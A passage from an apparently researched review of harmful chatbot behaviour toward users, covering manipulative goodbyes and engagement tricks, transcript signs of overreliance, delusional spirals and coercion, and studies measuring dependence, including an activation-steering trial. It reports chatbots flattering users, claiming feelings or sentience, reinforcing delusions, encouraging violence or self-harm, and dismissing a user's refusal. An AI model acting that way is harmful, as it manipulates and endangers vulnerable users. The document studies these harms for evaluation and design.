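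*Closing questions* are harder to judge. Chatbots often end an answer by offering several possible next steps. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes users feel in control while steering them away from disputing the answer they have just received, but the paper does not test this. Some closing questions are necessary, as when a pupil asks for help with "question 4" and the chatbot doesn't know which book. Those that follow a complete answer are more doubtful, and a developer who rewards a model for continued conversation, as Chai did, should expect more of them.

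*Paid intimacy* means charging for affection, for example by locking romantic messages behind a subscription. Joshi and colleagues argue that people who feel attached to a chatbot, or who believe it is neutral, will be easier to sell to. The patterns they describe include pressured selling and teasers, such as a character that mentions a photo and then asks for payment to show it. This is plausible, but a company's business model alone does not predict how its chatbot behaves. Chai carried advertisements and sold extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them.

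### Whether users notice, and whom they blame

A company might argue that people can spot these tricks and avoid them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 adults under 30 who already used language models. Participants read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. They said whether anything felt manipulative, which reply they preferred and who they thought was responsible.

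Almost all participants noticed the blatant manipulation. Thirty-one of the 34 recognised it in a sexual role-play, 31 in an unrequested list of products, and 29 in a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed padding (needless length or follow-up questions), and 17 noticed excessive flattery. The role-play was extreme, since a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexual with a 14-year-old, so that result doesn't show that people would notice a subtler line such as "I missed you". In all these cases, people would probably notice manipulation less often in everyday use, because participants had a neutral reply to compare and an interviewer who asked them about manipulation.

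Some participants recognised flattery as a tactic and still liked it. Eight preferred the flattering reply, and one participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another found it heart-warming when the chatbot praised a user for stopping medication, but felt deceived after reading the more careful reply.

Participants' views on responsibility depended on the scenario. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a chatbot that invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six held the user responsible for being taken in by flattery. One thought a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". The sample was small and young, most participants were students, and their opinions don't settle who is at fault. But people who blame the model or themselves seem less likely to complain to the company, so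 an auditor shouldn't be reassured by a low number of complaints.

### The case for the same features

Nearly every feature discussed here has a good use. Voice helps people who can't see a screen or who find typing difficult. With memory, a widower doesn't have to explain his wife's death every evening. Many people talk to fictional characters for fun, and want suspense and strong feelings for the same reasons novel readers do. Joshi and colleagues accept that some users welcome simulated emotion, and recommend that companies make it opt-in. Kran and colleagues count human-like behaviour as a dark pattern when companies use it irresponsibly, but they also cite research in which it comforted people and reduced loneliness.

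There is also much less evidence of harm than the length of the lists suggests. Shen and Yoon examined interfaces, Kran and colleagues scored replies, and De Freitas and colleagues measured a minute or so of extra chat. None of them measured lost sleep, damaged friendships or reduced autonomy. Some of the attraction may not come from any removable feature. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's account of later research by Shen and others, attributes addictive use partly to chatbots' ability to grant almost any request instantly and with little effort, which is also the main reason to use them.

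These are good reasons not to judge a product by counting its dark patterns, but they are a much weaker defence of features that work against what a user has just said they want. A user who says goodbye has said they want to leave, so an auditor can object to a reply that resists this without first proving lasting damage. Prolonging the conversation may also carry a risk of its own. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

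The experiments are strong enough for an auditor to ask a company to remove pleas, hints and restraint from the chatbot's replies to goodbyes. They also support checking those replies for claims of feeling. For notifications, gradual text, closing questions and paid intimacy, the studies described here suggest a plausible mechanism but don't measure an effect. The company can measure it by switching off one feature at a time for a random half of its users for several weeks. It should then compare how often people in each group stayed later than they meant to, whether they got what they came for, and how many minutes they spent.

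| Feature | Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a goodbye | The reply pleads, hints at something unsaid or ignores the farewell | Send 200 varied farewells after short and long chats, and have two people code the replies |
| Persona and voice | The chatbot poses as a human or a professional | Ask what it is, in text and aloud, early and late in a conversation |
| Claims of feeling | "I missed you" appears outside role-play that the user chose | Count such claims during ordinary tasks |
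| Memory | The app cites shared memories when the user tries to leave | Confide something to the app, then cancel, delete the memory and check that it has gone |
| Unprompted messages | Messages express longing or arrive late at night | Leave a test account idle for two weeks, log every message, then try to turn them off |
| Closing questions | A question follows an answer that was already complete | Cut the final question from a sample of replies and ask readers whether anything is missing |
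| Variable rewards | Gifts or special messages arrive at random | Ask for the rules that trigger them, then switch them off for half the users |
| Paid intimacy | An offer follows a painful disclosure or interrupts an affectionate exchange | Compare the offers made to test accounts that sound lonely and to ones that sound content |

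## Recognising harmful patterns in conversations

A product can pass every check on how it handles goodbyes and notifications while some of its users come to harm in ordinary-looking chats. To find those chats, a person or a classifier has to read transcripts, and the same words can mean different things. "I don't know what I'd do without you" might come from someone who can't get through a day without the chatbot, or from someone thanking it for fixing a spreadsheet. Evaluators and clinicians mostly need to recognise five patterns: emotional overreliance, withdrawal from people, deference to the chatbot's judgement, delusional spirals, and coercive or boundary-breaking behaviour by the chatbot.

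### A list of signs

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed list of signs, the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. It lists 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 resulting harms to the user, to particular relationships or to the user's wider social life. A harm counts only if the transcript links it to the chatbot, so sadness about a lost job doesn't count just because the user mentions it.

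The researchers applied the list to chats that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. They removed 41 transcripts that were purely role-played stories, which left 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five coders read each conversation, and the researchers kept a label if most of the coders agreed on it.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Times coded | Conversations |
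|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 457 | 58 |
| Sharing private life | Confides about family, health, money or mood | 608 | 35 |
| Parasocial trust | Seeks or accepts its advice on personal matters | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Turns to it for comfort or to steady a mood | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it settle what a feeling means or what to do about it | 87 | 13 |
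| Emotional contagion | Catches a mood from its words | 32 | 9 |
| Distress at a broken role | Gets upset when it acts out of character | 42 | 8 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Calls it more understanding or helpful than people are | 16 | 5 |
| No need for others | Reports less wish to talk to people | 5 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Uses it to fill a gap that people have left | 7 | 4 |
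| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Compulsive return | Tries to stop and fails | 1 | 1 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user turns (9.8%). Five conversations contained 61% of those turns. Relational harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

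The 63.2% is not the share of people who were overreliant, because confiding in the chatbot and treating it as a companion account for 62% of all the labels, and anyone who uses a companion app as its makers intend will probably do both. Four behaviours come closest to reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy: deference, exclusivity claims, no need for others and compulsive return. They appeared in at most 24 of the 114 conversations, or about a fifth. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

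Compulsive return may be rare in the table because the data are limited. Only 63 participants had usable dates, and half of those had chat histories spanning less than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show someone repeatedly failing to quit.

The harm figure also needs care because it counts "dependency" and "attachment" as harms. When emotional dependence and harm occur together, the coders may have labelled the same thing twice. In one quotation given as an example of dependency, a woman thanks her chatbot for making her feel better. Another user realised during a comforting chat how lonely they had been, which is sad but doesn't show that the chatbot left them worse off.

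### Emotional overreliance

The clearest signs are that the user breaks a limit they set for themselves, mentions harm from their use, or is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Suppose Ines writes at 2:50 a.m., "I said goodnight at midnight and I've opened this four times since. I can't settle until you answer." The chatbot replies, "Then I'm glad you came back. I'm always here." Ines has tried to stop and failed, and she can't calm down without a reply, but the chatbot treats her return as a good thing.

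People who are worried about their own use describe it in similar terms. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, by theme. The most common broad theme was difficulty with self-regulation, which included accounts of dependence, relapse and relationships that the chatbot had displaced. One of the communities is for people who feel addicted, so the study can't show how common these problems are, but it can help evaluators who need realistic phrases for a test.

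Emotional overreliance is easily confused with heavy use or a bad week. Someone who messages a chatbot at three in the morning may be a nurse on a night shift. A man whose wife died on Monday may write to a chatbot forty times by Friday, which would be worrying only if it continued and began to crowd out other things. Signs of overreliance include repeated attempts to cut down and activities the person has given up for the chatbot.

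### Withdrawal from people

In one harmful pattern, the user cancels plans, dismisses friends or a therapist as useless, or says that people are too much effort. A user might write, "Dad asked me to go bowling but I said I was ill. You're easier." A chatbot that answers "You never have to explain yourself here" is being kind, but it doesn't ask about the missed outing.

Teenagers' accounts show that support and withdrawal can go together. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) filtered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities by keyword, then used a language model to select posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. They grouped 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into 53 topics and seven themes. Users described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for real relationships, but also replacing people with the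 chatbot and having trouble at school and with friends. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial.

The researchers could not verify anyone's age. The keyword filter also favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often it happens.

A transcript can suggest that a user is withdrawing from other people when they aren't. People write about the friend who upset them and not the three they had lunch with, so a user who never mentions friends may still have them. Some users were isolated long before they started using the chatbot. Others have good reason to pull away, such as someone leaving a violent partner. It matters whether a user is becoming more or less isolated and why, and the surest way to find out is to ask them.

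### Deference to the chatbot's judgement

Suppose Ines pastes a message from a friend who forgot her birthday into a chatbot and writes, "Do I forgive her? Tell me what to say and I'll send it." The chatbot calls the friend manipulative and writes a reply for her to send. Ines writes, "Sent. What now?" She has let the chatbot judge her friend and decide what she does, without giving her own view. In transcripts, the signs are that the user asks for verdicts ("am I wrong?"), sends the chatbot's scripts unaltered, and returns for instructions at every step.

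The largest study of this pattern comes from researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each:

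- *Reality distortion potential*: the chatbot might lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or makes information up.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. A severe example is "I only trust your ethical guidance".
- *Action distortion potential*: the user leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the chatbot. In severe cases this happens across many parts of life.

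They also rated four amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. These were treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, relying on it in daily life, and being vulnerable, for example during a personal crisis.

Claude models screened and rated 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%), and the other two kinds were rarer. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The rates mostly rose with the severity of each amplifying factor.

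Some transcripts included evidence that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had taken on a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot wrote, which they then regretted ("it wasn't me"). Both figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to the same chat to report a regret.

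The ratings are rough. The researchers report that the classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues assessed over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise also occurred within high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain it. New models came out around that time, but the people who give ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide.

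Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even those in which they had adopted a false belief. They gave one much less often than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values, presumably because they had noticed that something was wrong. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did no harm.

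Deference is often harmless. Patients defer to doctors, and someone who asks how to politely decline a wedding invitation has usually made the decision themselves. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to submit to an authority, and some of the users who addressed Claude as "Master" were role-playing. Deference is less worrying when the user gives reasons, edits the draft or sometimes rejects the advice.

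### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper named Marek thinks he has found a pattern in the prime numbers, and the chatbot tells him it could transform cryptography. When he asks whether he is fooling himself, it answers that pioneers always doubt themselves. When two mathematicians ignore his emails, it suggests that they have understood what his discovery threatens. Because the chatbot treats both his doubts and the mathematicians' silence as signs that he is right, it becomes hard for anything to count against the belief.

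Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a feedback loop that would produce such an exchange:

1. The user voices a suspicion or a hope.
2. The chatbot, which preference training has inclined to agree, affirms it in fluent and confident language.
3. The user takes this as confirmation from an informed outsider, and the belief grows firmer.
4. The user's next message states the belief more strongly. It becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next reply, so that reply is likely to go further too.

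The user may also come to see the chatbot as the only companion who understands them, and spend less time with people who might question the belief. The researchers expect the risk to be higher for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence, and for people who are isolated or socially anxious.

They tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoid to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can make a person more paranoid. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their account speculative. Sharma and colleagues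 offer some support from real use. Most of the conversations they flagged for reality distortion escalated, and the usual mechanism was flattering agreement with the user's existing beliefs rather than invented facts.

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with chatbots is more figurative than accurate, because in the classic account a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without it, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The paper adds that nobody knows what most people in the reported cases would be diagnosed with. The objection to the label seems right, but all it takes for a user and a chatbot to reinforce a delusion is for the model to agree and the user to treat its agreement as evidence.

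*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of real delusional spirals. The researchers obtained chat logs, many through a support group, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 codes and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. On a sample, the model agreed with the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time.

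Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way, though the paper's introduction gives more than 80%. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Some devised rituals, such as pasting a special message into each new chat to bring "their" chatbot back.

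After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may have held people's attention, or people who were already absorbed may have written more romantically and for longer.

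Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they did not compare the rest with logs from ordinary users. GPT-4o may have flattered everyone at a similar rate, so an evaluator can't treat flattery or talk of AI consciousness as proof of a spiral. Moore and colleagues present the codes as a description of these 19 people, not as a test to apply to others.

Religious faith, amateur science and late-night speculation can all look like a delusional spiral in a transcript, and some people who say they are being followed are right. How a person handles evidence is a better guide than what they believe. If Marek had asked a mathematician to find the mistake and listened to the answer, he would have been an enthusiast. Warning signs include explaining away every objection, growing urgency, secrecy, and decisions about money, work or medication that rest on the belief. Psychosis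 is a clinical diagnosis that can't be made from a transcript alone.

### Coercion and broken boundaries

Sometimes the clearest warning is in the chatbot's own messages. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), by Renwen Zhang and colleagues, identifies 13 harmful behaviours by Replika in six categories: relational transgression, harassment and violence, verbal abuse and hate, encouragement of self-harm, misinformation, and privacy violations. Relational transgression made up 25.9% of the harmful behaviour. It means breaking the norms of a close relationship, for instance by ignoring what the other person has just confided.

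The taxonomy also gives the chatbot four possible roles. As perpetrator or instigator it starts the harm, and as facilitator or enabler it goes along with harm that the user has in mind. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied include examples of facilitating and enabling. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, apparently the discouragement figure used by mistake.) After users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

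Suppose Leila sets up a companion chatbot as an older brother who helps her practise for job interviews. After a week it starts to flirt. She writes, "Stop, that's weird, you're meant to be my brother," and it answers, "You don't really want me to stop. After everything I've done for you?" It has changed its role without asking, dismissed her refusal and tried to make her feel indebted. Namvarpour and colleagues found complaints about unwanted romantic or sexual turns like this in posts they classed as written by teenagers.

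Such behaviour can be mistaken for a fictional character that the user asked for, such as a jealous vampire. It can also be a technical failure. In one case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and the chatbot responded by asking his name. Losing track of a conversation isn't coercion, but the man was already heartbroken and felt that the chatbot wasn't listening. The reviewer should record the hurt whether the cause is coercion or a technical failure, though the developer will need to fix each differently.

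### Telling role-play from belief

Role-play can imitate all five patterns, and filters for it are imperfect. Nguyen and colleagues removed transcripts that were entirely role-play, but one of the 12 conversations they coded as harmful still centred on a fictional break-up. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Two of them then checked all 133 messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and rejected 51.

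Users who are role-playing tend to narrate in the third person, rewrite the character's lines, comment on the plot and end the scene without distress. Signs that a user has stopped playing include bringing in real names, dates and money, asking the character to remember things outside the story, or still being upset the next day. The user's own description of the relationship also helps. In one group of severe attachments on Claude.ai, more than half of the users explicitly called the relationship real.

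A user who starts a conversation as fiction may later take it as real. One of the 19 people in the log study began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A reviewer who marks a long chat as role-play on the first day should check it again later.

### One flag or a recurring pattern

Nguyen and colleagues found that open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. The two exceptions, "no need for others" and "compulsive return", are among the most telling, but they had only five examples and one example respectively, which is barely enough for a test. Three of the 12 successes were also based on only two to four conversations each.

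The test sets also contained one positive turn for every four negative ones, a much higher share than normal. Suppose a detector of deference finds 93% of the real cases at that ratio, and 93% of its flags are right. It then wrongly flags 7 of every 400 negative turns. In the full set of conversations, where only 87 of 12,726 turns showed deference, it would find 81 of them and wrongly flag about 221 others, so only 27% of its flags would be right. The real figure might be better, because the researchers chose half of the negative test turns to be difficult.

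Heavy attachment is rarer still. Take a classifier that detects 95% of heavily attached users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). At the 0.15% that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, it is right in about one flag out of eight:

share of flags that are right = (0.95 × 0.0015) / (0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.125

Among 100,000 users, that means about 142 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. A flag still raises the chance that a user is heavily attached from one in 667 to one in eight. In a clinic where a third of patients are heavily attached, about 98% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

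Waiting for a second flag helps only if the errors are independent. If they are, about 135 heavily attached users and 10 others will be flagged twice, so 93% of the double flags will be right. But a novelist who writes love scenes every night will keep triggering the same false alarm. If half of the wrongly flagged users are flagged again for the same reason, only about 21% of the double flags will be right. A recurring pattern is therefore much better evidence if it combines different signs, such as a broken resolution to stop, a cancelled plan and a request for permission, than if it repeats a single sign.

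Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need more evidence of a harmful pattern to justify a more intrusive response, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes one. A single flag can justify a gentle change in the chatbot's next reply, because a wrongly flagged user loses almost nothing. But if the company cut off access or contacted a relative on the same evidence, seven out of eight such interventions would affect the wrong person.

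If a user sends even one message about suicide or about hurting someone, the chatbot should respond to the danger straight away, because someone could die while it waits for a pattern to emerge. A chatbot that overrides a refusal or encourages violence also needs correcting after one confirmed case, since the correction applies to the product and doesn't restrict users.

When a pattern develops slowly, the response can grow with the evidence. If Tomas mentions once that he skipped bowling, the chatbot can ask how things are with his dad. If over three weeks he also stops mentioning his friends, says that nobody else understands him and asks the chatbot whether he should go to school, a trained person should review the case, under privacy rules that he and his parents were told about in advance. That person should then talk to Tomas, because he may have been seeing his friends all along.

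## Measuring dependence in users

Chat logs can't show whether a user still sees their friends, so researchers use questionnaires that turn users' answers into a score. They also run trials that assign people to different chatbots and compare their scores some weeks later. The scores are easy to misread because the questionnaires measure several different things under similar names. A person who counts as dependent on one questionnaire may appear untroubled on another.

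### What the scores mean

One of the earliest questionnaires made for chatbots is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Yu, Chen and Yang, 2024). Its 11 items are based on the diagnostic criteria for internet gaming disorder, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the scale in a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial also used a measure of emotional dependence, adapted from one for dependence on people, and two general measures of loneliness and social contact. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire with separate scores for dependence on chatbots for tasks and for relationships.

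| Measure | Sample item | Items and answers | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | 11, from 1 to 5 | Use is hard to control and disrupts life |
| Emotional dependence | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 5, from 1 to 5 | Losing the chatbot would feel unbearable |
| UCLA loneliness scale, short form | "I feel left out" | 8, from 1 to 4 | The person often feels alone |
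| Lubben social network scale | How many friends they could call on for help | 6, from 0 to 5 | The person has more contact and support |
| LLM-D12, instrumental | "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | 6, from 1 to 6 | The person leans on it for tasks and decisions |
| LLM-D12, relationship | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | 6, from 1 to 6 | The person treats it as company |

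Clinicians should read the individual answers on the problematic-use scale, because the average can hide serious problems. Suppose Ines strongly agrees that she loses sleep over the chatbot, has failed to cut down and hides her use from her family, and strongly disagrees with the other eight items. Her average is (3 × 5 + 8 × 1) / 11, or about 2.1 out of 5. A classmate who mildly disagrees with all 11 items scores 2.0. Both scores fall well below the midpoint, but Ines probably needs help and her classmate doesn't.

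*Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026) tested the scale on 301 adults and found a single factor, meaning that people's answers rise and fall together closely enough to treat as one quantity. That justifies adding up the answers, but it doesn't show that people with the same total have equally serious problems. Raw averages can't be compared directly between studies, because the original scale had four answer options and later studies have used five.

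The emotional-dependence items are strongly worded. One describes an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot becomes distant, and few people will agree with that after a week of ordinary use. In the trial, the average score at that point was 1.45 out of 5. A scale like this can identify severe cases but will miss most milder dependence.

The loneliness and social-contact scales have a different weakness because psychologists wrote them before anyone could befriend a chatbot. One loneliness item is "I can find companionship when I want it". A man with a companion chatbot might sincerely agree, and his loneliness score would improve even if he had stopped seeing people. The Lubben items count friends "online" as well as nearby, so he might include the chatbot. Anyone giving these scales to chatbot users should tell them whether to count the chatbot.

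### Task dependence and relational dependence

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, argue that addiction-based scales conflate different kinds of reliance. Someone who uses a chatbot intensively to work faster can get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12 is meant to distinguish these two kinds of reliance.

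Yankouskaya and colleagues tested 26 items on 526 British adults and kept the 12 that worked best. Each subscale runs from 6 to 36. The published item averages add up to about 21 for instrumental dependency and 14 for relationship dependency. For Tran and colleagues' 386 Spanish participants, the totals are about 16 and 13, even though that study accepted only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. An instrumental score of 19 would therefore be above average in the Spanish sample and below average in the British one. The difference could come from the people, the translation or the recruitment, so calling a score high requires a local comparison.

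The evidence that the subscales measure separate things is good but not overwhelming. In the British data, a two-factor model fitted the answers far better than a one-factor model. Another test requires each set of items to share more variance with its own factor than the two factors share with each other. The instrumental items only just passed, with 0.504 against 0.503. The two factors were more clearly separate in the Spanish data, though by some measures the model's overall fit was slightly below the usual standard.

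The LLM-D12 has no items on failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or neglected work, and the closest item is about losing track of time. Yankouskaya and colleagues left these out deliberately because they hold that dependency need not mean dysfunction. They checked the scores against trust in the model, internet addiction and attitudes to AI, but not against later harm. The LLM-D12 can therefore indicate what kind of reliance a person has, but the problematic-use items are better at showing whether that reliance is out of control.

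Users may mean something different by "dependence" than existing scales measure. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, but their scores on existing scales did not indicate dependence in the group as a whole. They described dependence as constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and they worried about losing abilities and confidence. Some may have meant only that they depend on AI the way people depend on a car. But a company that relied on the standard scales would largely miss a complaint that a quarter of these users made about themselves.

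### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished the study and followed its rules. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). The neutral voice's system prompt called for a formal and efficient manner, and the engaging voice's called for a spirited and captivating one. Each person also got one of three kinds of topic, which made nine groups. Some people chose their own topics, some received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Everyone had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

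In the result that drew most attention, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily time was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on the four-point scale and 0.10 points more emotional dependence on the five-point scale. Daily use was also low, averaging 5.3 minutes overall and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

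This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the version and the topic at random but let participants decide how long to go on after the first five minutes. Lonely people may have more to say to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, which helps but can't account for later events. If someone's marriage broke down in the second week, they would probably have become lonelier and talked longer, and the analysis would have linked the two.

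On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible explanations.

Their comparisons between the assigned groups should have been more reliable. But the advantage for voice in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, came from an analysis that adjusted for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself had affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. In the same analysis, people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. More than 60% of those enrolled had dropped out or been excluded, some for not keeping to their assigned version. A revision from October 2025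 reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so these differences shouldn't guide design.

### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned participants to versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly it encouraged a bond, which is what most people worry about. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and alter internally.

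As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they computed one further list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at a middle layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

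steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it jokes, shows emotion and claims experiences of its own, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A system prompt could also tell a chatbot to be warm, but users can get it to depart from that instruction. When simulated users told the chatbot to change its manner, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point, though they were tested at λ = ±1.5, stronger than any dose in the trials. Separately, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

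The vector did raise the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the warmer chatbots were probably still more flattering, so the results can't fully separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten stayed to the end. The trial also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies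 are weaker than comparisons within either.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each session how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting, which they call separation distress, was the weekly item, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

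The table compares the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All answers are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average gap over the month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not reliable | No reliable change in the gap |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warmer models |
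| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| Friend rather than tool | +14.5 | No reliable change |

Over time, people liked the warm models somewhat less and gradually came to like the cold ones. But people who used warm models grew sadder about stopping while feeling less understood. Kirk and colleagues take this as an early sign of wanting without liking. They point out that in a good human relationship the excitement also fades, but the sense of being understood tends to grow.

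Separation distress rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of the rise may be ordinary sadness at an ending. The gaps also compare warm models with cold ones, so they overstate how much a warm model differs from a normal one. A few points out of 100 on a single item also falls short of what a clinician would call dependence.

The researchers also measured behaviour by announcing at the end that the servers would be shut down and letting participants either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The paper describes this as twice as likely as after a single session, but the odds doubled, not the probability, which implies a rate of about 28% after one session. Warm and cold models did not differ reliably on average.

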